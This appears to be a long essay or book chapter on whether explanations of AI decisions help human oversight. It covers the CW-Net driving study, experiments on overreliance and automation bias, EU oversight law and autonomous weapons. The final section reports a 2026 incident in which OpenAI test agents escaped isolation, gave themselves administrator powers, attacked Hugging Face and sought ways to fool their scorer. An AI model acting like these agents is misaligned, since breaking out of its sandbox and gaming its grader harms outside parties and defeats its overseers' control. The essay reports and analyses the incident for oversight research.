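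CW-Net sits in the middle of the planner and converts the planner's activations into a probability for each concept. The planner's last stage has to use those probabilities to score the routes. The driver sees the same concepts on a display while the car is moving. Unlike a probe, CW-Net takes part in the decision. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, calls its explanations causally faithful because the concepts help produce the decision. Tomov is a senior author of the study and works for Motional.

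A toy planner with two concepts and two options shows how this works. Suppose that stopping always scores 0, and that

score of driving on = 2 − 4 × P(stopped vehicle) − 4 × P(cyclist)

The real planner compares many more routes, and the numbers here are invented, but the rows correspond to situations the researchers met on the road.

| Scene | P(stopped vehicle) | P(cyclist) | Score of driving on | Planner's choice |
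|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 0.1 | 0 | 1.6 | Drive on |
| Traffic cone, no vehicle | 0.8 | 0 | −1.2 | Stop |
| The same place without the cone | 0.8 | 0 | −1.2 | Stop |
| Cyclist ahead | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.4 | Drive on |

Anyone who can see the two probabilities can predict the choice. Someone who sees only the car might blame the cone.

### Three cases on the road

The safety driver did this when the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone and he assumed that the cone was the reason. When the researchers removed the cone, the car still stopped. The display pointed to a stopped vehicle ahead, although there was none. Tomov attributes this phantom vehicle to the planner's training data. Removing the cone was the same kind of test as changing one input to the loan formula, and the display showed the researchers what to suspect next.

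The second case was more dangerous. The car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, so the driver reasonably believed it had taken the cyclist into account. But the display gave "close to cyclist" a low value. The Rundown AI's *MIT's CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, a newsletter summary of the *Nature* paper, explains that the car's sensing software had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not set up to receive that information. The planner kept choosing routes that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency braking system kept stopping the car.

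The driver became more cautious near the cyclist before anyone had worked out the full cause. Without the display, each safe stop would have been a reason to trust the planner more. This is the best example so far of what knowing a machine's reasons is supposed to do, which is to expose a right answer reached for the wrong reason. (The cyclist, however, owed their safety to the backup brake, which works whether or not anyone understands the planner.)

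The remaining case, involving parked cars, is weaker evidence. According to the preprint, the researchers used a variant of CW-Net there that ran in parallel with the planner and did not affect its decision. This variant was a probe, so the display could not show that a concept caused the car to stop or move.

All three cases come from a few situations and one type of planner. Motional used an older experimental version with known gaps, so the display had flaws to reveal. CW-Net hardly affected performance, with Tomov reporting a difference of less than 1 per cent in driving ability. But even a company that has always explained its old planner's faults correctly may struggle with a newer planner whose faults nobody has identified.

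### Beliefs, predictions and crashes

One driver's experience could be luck, so the researchers also ran online experiments. In the preprint, 120 participants rated how far they agreed with the driver's mistaken belief about the car. The average was 3.37 among those who had CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 among those who did not. This large difference suggests that most people would have made the driver's mistake. But the explanation contradicted the mistaken belief, so participants could have given it up simply because they trusted the display. We therefore cannot tell from the ratings whether they understood the car.

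The published version measures whether people can predict what the car will do, which is more useful. According to The Rundown AI, one online study had nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and another analysed 99 people after removing those who failed attention checks. In the second study, participants who weren't shown CW-Net's concepts saw information about speed and steering. People shown the concepts predicted the car's behaviour better, including during surprising events.

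Nobody has established that CW-Net reduces crashes. The participants predicted the car's behaviour from recordings and had no steering wheel to intervene with, and people were driving the car manually during the public-road recordings. The researchers' project page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, and says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a commercial display would have to avoid distracting them. A driver who spent two seconds reading a number at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about 28 metres.

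### A real cause under the wrong name

CW-Net's explanations are guaranteed to be faithful only about how its concepts affect the planner's scores. If the number called "stopped vehicle" goes up, the scores change because of it, but the number could also go up when there is no stopped vehicle.

In the preprint, the network's reports of concepts have a *precision* of 23 per cent, meaning that a little less than one in four were correct. The rarity of the concepts can account for much of this low figure, as with the detector of rare deception. If a concept is present in 1 per cent of moments, a network that detects it in 90 per cent of those moments and reports it by mistake in 3 per cent of the others has a precision of 23 per cent.

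How useful a false report is depends on why it is false. In the case of the cone, the planner was apparently treating an empty road as if it had a stopped vehicle on it, so the false report alerted the driver to the planner's mistake. But a number labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" might instead rise at any junction where cars often queue. Seeing an empty road, the driver would conclude that the planner had made a mistake about a vehicle, when it was responding to the junction. She would then make wrong predictions about the next junction, even though the number had caused the car to stop.

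Removing the cone rules it out as the cause, but to confirm the label the researchers would also have to add and remove real vehicles in the road and vary the junction. Another complication is *concept leakage*. A probability can take any value between 0 and 1, so it can hold more information than a yes or no. During training, the planner's last stage may come to rely on that extra information, which the label doesn't describe.

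So a causally faithful explanation may be false as people understand it. The loan formula had no such problem because income meant income.

### The flat with three bathrooms

Weld and others hoped that explanations would help people know when to trust a machine and when to overrule it. The car study fits that hope, but earlier experiments with more people and better controls mostly failed to confirm it.

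Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people in four experiments to estimate the prices of flats in New York with help from a model. Everyone in the main groups saw the same flats and the same predicted prices, but only some saw how the model worked, including the weight it gave each feature. The model used either eight features or just two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. The two-feature model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

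People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were clearly better at guessing what it would predict, so in that sense they understood it. But on ordinary flats they followed its advice no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box followed theirs, although they would have done better by copying its predictions.

The researchers tested whether people could catch mistakes by showing them odd flats, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to the model's price, because the model doesn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. People who could see how the model worked did worse, staying closer to its far too high price than people who saw a black box. In case New York prices had confused people, the researchers repeated the experiment with prices a tenth as high and got the same result.

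Two changes removed the disadvantage. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own price before they learned anything about the model, and those who could see its workings then corrected its mistakes about as well as those who couldn't. In the fourth, some participants were warned that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. With the warning, seeing the workings did no significant harm. The researchers infer that the extra information had been drawing people's attention away from the flat itself. That fits the results, but people who could predict the model well may also have been anchored by its high price.

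The participants were members of the public doing small paid jobs online, and the flat with three bathrooms was invented. A professional valuer would probably find it absurd. Even so, the experiment separates the ability to predict a model from the ability to correct it, which are easy to confuse. The people who could best predict the model were among the worst at correcting it.

### Persuaded by good and bad advice

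Another possible reason for the disappointing results is that the models were so much more accurate than people that human involvement could add little except errors. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found that the AI was far more accurate than people in almost every earlier study that seemed to favour explanations. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, the AI alone 87 per cent, and people with the AI 74.6 per cent. The explanations had brought people's accuracy closer to the AI's, but the AI alone was still more accurate.

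Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They had 1,626 participants judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answer logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools. Some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in a review or a written argument for an answer. Some of these explanations came from a human expert.

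People and the AI together did better than either alone on every task, but explanations did not significantly improve their joint performance. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy often rose when the AI was right and fell when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

For someone whose job is to catch mistakes, this is worse than no effect. On a question with two possible answers,

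team accuracy = share of advice that is right × chance of accepting it + share that is wrong × chance of rejecting it

Here is an invented example with 100 questions, of which the AI gets 80 right:

| | Advice and confidence | With an explanation as well |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 68 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

The team is as accurate as before, but it now catches eight of the machine's mistakes instead of twelve. This does no harm if accepting a wrong answer is about as bad as rejecting a correct one, as with beer reviews. If the mistakes are wrong drug doses or an AI agent's attempts to delete records, the explanation has weakened the safeguard.

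The researchers also tried giving the case for only the AI's preferred answer when the AI was confident, and for both answers when it was not. This seemed to push people in the right direction but did not significantly improve the results. In a pilot study, showing the case for both answers reduced people's tendency to follow wrong advice. Highlighting words that support one answer may persuade readers to stop before they reach the sentence that contradicts it.

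AI professionals can also place too much trust in explanations. MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020) describes a Microsoft study in which 11 of the company's AI professionals used two popular interpretability tools on a model trained on census data. The tools helped some of them find missing data, but participants also over-trusted and misread the charts, and became keener to deploy the model even when something seemed wrong. This happened even when the researchers had altered the explanations to make no sense. Some participants made up reasons for the oddities. A survey of about 200 machine-learning professionals found similar confusion.

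### What 106 experiments have in common

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups divided by the typical spread within them, to compare studies that measured different things. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

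| Comparison | Effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, on tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beats people | −0.54 |

People generally do better with an AI's help, but a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and machines divide the work.

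Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks. When identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached only 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine. If so, supervision works best where the machine is weaker than its supervisor, but people who worry about losing control are mostly thinking of stronger machines.

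The figures measure average performance, so they don't show that supervisors are useless. A supervisor who slightly worsens a thousand routine decisions but stops one disaster may be well worth having. The experiments vary enormously, and the finding about explanations comes from comparing studies that differ in many other ways. However, Bansal and colleagues directly compared people with and without explanations, and their result is consistent with that finding. Most of the experiments used short questions with a fixed set of answers, and all predate the AI agents that now work for hours on their own.

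### Why supervisors stop checking

*Automation bias* is the tendency of supervisors to accept a machine's output without checking it. It can lead them to ignore other information, including what they see themselves. A related problem is *complacency*, in which supervisors stop watching because the machine has worked well so far. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, reportedly felt tempted to adjust their own estimates of a child's risk to match the county software's.

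Psychologists who study pilots and plant operators have known for decades that people have trouble supervising automated systems. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations automate a decision because a computer makes it faster or better than a person, and then ask a person to check the computer. The operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge added that even highly motivated people cannot pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens, and that operators who no longer do a job themselves lose the skill they would need to take over.

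A person who supervises a reliable but imperfect machine tends to become complacent, rely on it too much, or doubt her own judgement when it disagrees with her. Some philosophers now call this the *control problem*, though writers on AI safety often use the same phrase for the question of how to control a superintelligence. These tendencies affect experts as well as beginners, and training does little to remove them. A second supervisor may not help either, since each may leave the checking to the other.

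Reliability makes the problem worse up to a point. The figures below are invented, but they follow the pattern that the research describes:

| Machine's mistakes per 1,000 decisions | Share the supervisor catches | Mistakes that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 50 | 30% | 35 |
| 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 |

When the machine improves from 100 mistakes to 50, more mistakes get through, because its supervisor has relaxed. Her inattention stops mattering only when the machine is very reliable. The philosophers therefore advise organisations not to leave a person merely watching a machine in high-stakes work unless the machine makes considerably fewer mistakes than a skilled human. Otherwise, organisations should divide the job, so that the machine does the parts it can do almost perfectly and the person has real work to do on the rest.

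New Zealand's accident compensation agency designed its claims system this way in 2018. The program could accept a simple claim, such as a cut that needed stitches, but had to pass anything complicated to staff. It could not refuse a claim, so its worst mistake was to pay someone it should not have.

The bottom row of the table is less reassuring about loss of control, because it counts all mistakes as equal. A machine with an unintended aim might make 999 decisions perfectly and do something irreversible in the thousandth, when everyone had stopped checking because of its good record. The drivers in the Motional car had the advantage of knowing that they were testing an experimental planner and expecting it to go wrong.

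### When checking is cheap

Explanations sometimes do reduce overreliance on AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The researchers suspected that people decide whether checking the AI is worth the effort, and that most explanations in earlier experiments had not made checking easier.

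In studies where people solved mazes with a machine's help, they relied on its wrong answers more when the maze was hard to solve alone. On hard mazes, an easy-to-follow explanation, such as a route marked on the maze, reduced that reliance because people could see whether the route ran through a wall. An explanation that took as much effort to check as solving the maze helped much less. Paying people more for correct answers also made them rely less on wrong ones.

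A simplified version of their idea is that a supervisor checks an answer when

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the machine is wrong, L is what a mistake costs her, and C is the effort of checking. Suppose the machine is wrong 10 per cent of the time and a mistake costs her a dollar. Checking is then worth 10 cents to her. If it takes 30 cents' worth of effort, she will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation that cuts the effort to 5 cents makes checking worthwhile. But if the machine improves until it is wrong only 4 per cent of the time, checking is worth 4 cents and she stops again. On this account complacency is partly a reasonable response to a reliable machine.

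It becomes dangerous when the supervisor bears only a small part of L. An employee who approves a disastrous action might lose an afternoon, while thousands of other people lose their savings. Holding her responsible raises L for her. In a 2000 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, participants who had to answer for their performance or their accuracy showed less automation bias, though later reviewers did not consider the result conclusive. Another approach is to raise p by deliberately inserting mistakes into the machine's output to keep supervisors alert, but this needs more testing.

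The effort that checking takes also helps to explain why the car's display worked when so many explanations failed. A driver can check "Approaching stopped vehicle" by looking through the windscreen. Highlighted words in a beer review show a reader where to look, but she must still read the rest to find out whether the conclusion is right. The weights in the pricing model showed people exactly how it reached its price, but not whether three bathrooms made sense.

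By the same reasoning, a coding agent's fluent, page-long explanation of its repair may be less useful to a supervisor than a test she can run in ten seconds. But people can't directly check some of what they most want to know about an advanced system, such as whether it is pursuing an aim it doesn't mention, and an explanation of it may be as hard to check as the system itself.

In the experiment with the flats, the one clear success for transparency came from the researchers rather than the participants. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see that their model put a high value on each extra bathroom, whatever the rest of the flat was like. They used this to predict where the model would fail and to design the odd flats. They say this would have been harder with a black box. They were working as designers, with time to think and a reason to look for faults, while the participants had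 a series of flats to price and were paid a fixed fee for finishing.

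## What does the law require people to know and be able to do?

European Union legislators have turned much of the argument for understanding AI into legal duties, and they usually pair a right to know something with a power to act on it. Their main law is the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Many of its strictest rules cover *high-risk* systems, which are AI systems for uses listed in an annex, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and border control, and AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. A system's *provider* is the company that makes it, and its *deployer* is the organisation that uses it.

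### The five duties of Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things the provider must enable a supervisor to do, as far as appropriate and proportionate.

She must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance. This is knowledge of how the system behaves in general. A radiologist could have it by knowing that a program tends to miss small tumours in dense tissue, even if nobody could tell her why it had cleared a particular patient.

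The person overseeing the machine must also remain aware that people tend to rely too much on its output. The drafters evidently knew the research on automation bias, but this duty has the weakest evidence behind it, because training does little to reduce the bias.

Article 14's duty to interpret the output correctly, using whatever interpretation tools are available, comes closest to requiring an explanation of why the system produced it. Suppose a credit program gives an applicant a risk score of 8 out of 10, meaning that she is riskier than seven in ten other applicants. A supervisor who reads this as an 80 per cent chance of default has misread it, and the provider should have prevented that. But a supervisor can read a score correctly without knowing what produced it, and Article 14 does not expressly require a faithful explanation of each decision.

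The remaining duties require that the supervisor be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, or decide not to use the system at all. The supervisor must also be able to interrupt it, with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state. Stopping can itself be dangerous, as when a car stops in the fast lane. For an AI agent moving a hospital's records, the provider would have to work out beforehand what would count as a safe state if the agent were stopped halfway.

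Article 26 covers the decision to act by requiring deployers to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a time within which a supervisor must be able to react, so a provider whose system acts in milliseconds would have to argue that people can still oversee it "effectively".

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If they checked it together, each might rely on the other. However, national or EU law can waive the second check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match can do a great deal of harm in these areas.

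### Assessing the impact before use

Article 14 mostly covers the system itself, while Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess how a high-risk system may affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, they must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and what specific harm it may do them. They must also say who will oversee it, what they will do if the harm occurs and how people can complain. They then send the results to the authority that supervises the market.

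The lender in the loan example would have to make this assessment, because the duty covers credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, as well as public bodies and private companies that provide public services. The lender could foresee the formula's effect on young people, but it would be less likely to foresee that a refusal can worsen an applicant's next score, because that effect appears only after the system has been running. Deployers must update an assessment when they themselves consider it out of date. A private employer that uses a program to sort job applications usually has no duty to make an assessment, although hiring is a high-risk use.

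### What a refused customer can demand

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right to contest decisions that a machine makes about them without human involvement. They can also express their point of view and demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about what that phrase meant.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on its judgment in case C-203/22, describes the dispute that settled much of this question. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. The information the company later gave her showed that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet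 had broken the GDPR, and a court in Vienna then asked the Court of Justice what exactly the company had to tell her.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach the result. This amounts to a legal requirement that the explanation be faithful, which a plausible account of some other calculation would not meet. If the company's "actual" profiling differed from what it had told her, it had to explain the difference too. The explanation also has to be concise and intelligible, so neither the algorithm itself nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

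The judges suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the loan example, the lender could tell the applicant that she would have passed with a debt of 1⅓ instead of 2, without giving her the formula. A lender with a neural network could work this out by changing her debt in the input and running the program again, without examining the network's internal workings. So a company can sometimes meet this standard with a system whose own engineers do not understand how it reaches its decisions.

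The judges justified the right by reasoning that people cannot properly contest a machine's decision if they do not understand why it went against them. But the applicant may still be unable to tell whether the explanation is true. The court in Vienna had asked whether the information must be full enough for her to check that. The judges in Luxembourg did not require this, though she does have a right to see her data and her credit profile. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. The judges ruled out an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

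The GDPR right has a gap where a person makes the final decision with a machine's advice. The Court narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions that a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output. It applies to most of the uses listed in the Act's annex, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

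A deployer could comply by telling a job applicant that a program ranked her 40th of 200, that a manager interviewed the first 20, and that her qualifications counted against her. It might not have to explain why the program gave her that rank. The right also applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. A commentary published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that it may therefore remain secondary to the GDPR. BEUC (2026), the European consumers' federation, wants deployers to give people enough information to challenge a decision effectively, the standard the Court applied to the GDPR.

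### The dates after the Omnibus

Most of the AI Act's duties on high-risk systems are not yet binding. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 EU legislators postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR right to an explanation | 25 May 2018 |
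| Duties on general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Article 86, right to an explanation | 2 August 2026, though its effect before December 2027 is doubtful |
| Article 27, impact assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for the uses listed in the annex | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

Article 86 kept its original date, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page also gives, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. But the right to an explanation concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until then, and a court would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

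The Omnibus also contains a large exception for older systems. If a provider puts a hiring program on the market in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if the provider later changes its design significantly. The provider can keep selling copies of the same model. Public authorities and their suppliers, however, must bring older systems into compliance by August 2030. The Omnibus also weakened a general duty to make sure that staff understand the AI they use. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

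### What developers must know about their models

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how they can meet them. The code's signatories must always assess four *systemic risks*: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which the code describes as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

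Signatories commit to examining a model's capabilities, such as whether it can evade human oversight, and its propensities, such as whether it tends to deceive people or resist changes to its goals. They must also consider what its surroundings allow it to do, such as which tools it can use. They must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, test the model with up-to-date methods and report to the EU's AI Office, which supervises them. In the report, they must justify releasing the model and explain how they intend it to behave.

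These rules require developers to know a good deal about what a model does and might do, but they can release it without knowing why it does those things. The code mentions transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning only as an example of a safeguard they might use. That may have been realistic, because in 2025 no developer could have given a reliable account of a large model's aims, and a strict requirement to give one would have amounted to a ban. But a propensity test may not detect a hidden aim if the model recognises the test.

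The code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it and Meta refused, though Meta still has to meet the underlying duties in some other way. The Omnibus describes such codes as having limited legal effect. But the Omnibus also lets the AI Office order companies to explain and give access to the systems they build on their own general-purpose models, and fine them if they don't comply. Such an order can only make a company disclose what it knows about its system, so it won't yield an explanation if nobody has one.

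### Weapons that nobody can predict

The proposal closest to making understanding a condition of use concerns weapons. Since 2015, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has urged states to agree on limits for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The ICRC (2022) recommends banning those whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, because such weapons have indiscriminate effects. A commander must distinguish soldiers from civilians, and cannot do so without knowing what the weapon will hit.

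The original wording concerned only a weapon's effects, so a commander could satisfy it with good evidence from trials. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) extends it to weapons whose *functioning* people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Under this wording, a weapon that performed well in every trial might still be unlawful if nobody could explain how it chose its targets. Much would depend on how states interpreted "sufficiently", since almost any weapon that recognises targets with a neural network would fail a strict reading.

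The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, however predictable they are. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) cites an ICRC expert's view that these weapons reduce human life to data and machine operations. Better explanations of the weapons' decisions would not meet this objection, because it does not depend on how well people understand them.

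No treaty contains either ban. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called in 2023 for new rules by 2026. They repeated the call in August 2026, warning that the world was "dangerously close" to letting machines target humans on their own (Al-Monitor, 2026). A group of government experts, meeting under the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, held its final session from 31 August to 4 September. In a paper for that session, the ICRC (2026) asked states to keep the elements already in the group's draft report and add a ban on weapons that target people directly. It also wanted the convention's review conference, due in Geneva in November, to start negotiations on a new protocol. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a single government can block them. Liu and Xu note that governments broadly share the ideal of meaningful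 human control but disagree about what it requires in practice.

### Green's objection

Ben Green made the best-known case against oversight rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to supervise algorithms as the policies expect. He argued that the policies also do harm. A government that could not otherwise defend a faulty algorithm can adopt it by promising that a person will have the final say, and that person may then take the blame for the algorithm's mistakes.

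In 2016, in the case of Eric Loomis, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing, although the company that produced the score kept its method secret. The court required written warnings about the score's limits and said that the score must not determine the sentence. It accepted an unexplained score because judges kept their discretion, but nobody had to show that judges who read the warnings would give the score its proper weight.

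Green proposed putting the burden on institutions. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it is better than the policies he criticised because it makes the provider responsible for design, names automation bias, and adds oversight to other requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and risk management. This fairly answers the charge that oversight takes the place of a sound system, but it does not answer his evidence that people cannot do the job, since naming automation bias does not remove it. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes an expert who complains that too many people still regard oversight as a cure-all.

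Regulators could respond to that evidence by testing whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) discusses how to check that providers and deployers have met these duties. A checklist would be easy to complete, but it would establish only that a stop button and a training course exist. A trial would be more useful. The provider could give typical supervisors 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and count how many errors they catch. If supervisors caught fewer with an explanation than without one, the provider ought to remove the explanation, even though Article 14 seems to encourage such interpretation tools. Enforcing the rule this way would be close to what Green proposed. The drafters left room for such trials by requiring that people can oversee a system "effectively", but did not make them compulsory.

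Another reply is that oversight need not depend on the person at the screen. A refused applicant has much more reason than a bored employee to look for a mistake, because she alone bears the consequences. The rights to an explanation give her something to check, and the power to override lets somebody correct the mistake. Green's evidence about inattentive supervisors does not apply to her. However, she can help only with decisions that she knows about and that go against her, so she will not report a loan that the program should have refused, or an aim of the program's that has not yet harmed anyone.

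## Did knowing the reasons lead developers to act?

People outside a company can rarely stop a dangerous model, so the decision to act usually falls to its developer. Developers faced that decision after several incidents in 2026. In each case, we can ask whether the developer acted because it had learned why its models misbehaved or simply because it had learned what they did.

### The warnings before the attack

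The best-documented case is the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into software through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret code, the *flag*, as proof. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet.

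In May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training could not get a file it needed for its task, so it left a note asking for the file in a software store that many agents shared. Other agents found such notes and began to use the store as a message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet without permission. The team gave a warning, but *Deviant Machines* (2026), a study of such incidents, concludes that it did not lead to an adequate response.

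On 27 June an alarm led staff to the message board again, and they linked it to ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that OpenAI need not stop the run. A week later the agents' traffic crashed the store, and staff found that agents had given themselves administrator powers over it. They rebuilt the store, closed the weakness and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board and its significance, although the staff on call had found it nine days earlier.

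Within a day, agents had reached the internet by another route and set up a new board. From 11 to 13 July, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, accessed private data and took over part of the company's production systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a series of signs in the earlier weeks that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

OpenAI's staff therefore knew a good deal about what the agents were doing and still let the tests continue. They had less idea why. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

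(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

An agent with an impossible task keeps looking for another way to pass, so closing one route doesn't stop the search. Anyone who had understood this on 6 July would have expected more trouble on 7 July. This is the best evidence in the episode that knowing the reasons could have led to a better decision. But OpenAI could also have avoided the attack with a rule to stop any test when its agents break out, which it could follow without knowing their motives.

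### Stopping the model before explaining it

| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Agents in the test were using a message board | Let the run continue |
| 5 to 7 July | Agents had taken control of the software store | Rebuilt it and resumed the tests |
| 19 to 20 July | Agents had probably broken into Hugging Face | Blocked the test and told Hugging Face |
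| 25 July | The outline of the attack | Stopped all training and use of the research model |
| 29 July | The same, in more detail | Agreed to an outside inquiry into the agents' reasoning |
| 18 August | The inquiry's early findings | Announced a two-week pause in some training |
| 26 August | The inquiry's published findings | Published new rules for monitoring and stopping models |

Hugging Face acted on even less information. It locked the agents out on 13 July and still did not know which model was responsible when it disclosed the break-in three days later. By then most of the agents had stopped anyway. Many of their runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, and the outside investigators never found out why.

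OpenAI shut down the research model four days before the inquiry began. It already had a rough idea of the models' motive, since it had announced that they were only trying to solve the test (Fortune, 2026). But this idea probably didn't lead to the shutdown, because it made the agents look less dangerous.

The August pause is harder to judge. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release. By then the investigators had sent OpenAI two private reports, so their findings may have contributed to the pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, two days after the findings were published. Going by these dates, both pauses began before publication.

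Acting first also made the attack harder to explain. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model, so the investigators had only the records. They could not put the model back in the same situation, change one thing and see whether it still attacked.

### What the agents were trying to find out

Two investigators from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive was to learn how the *scorer* (the program that marks the test) worked, and that stealing the answers mattered less.

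The agents hardly needed the answers, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, and any of them could produce the correct one. But they had also inferred from the paper describing the test that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They went to Hugging Face for records that might show how to fool the scorer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the transcript check, and an agent could have passed just by submitting the flag.

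METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruits. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
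| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

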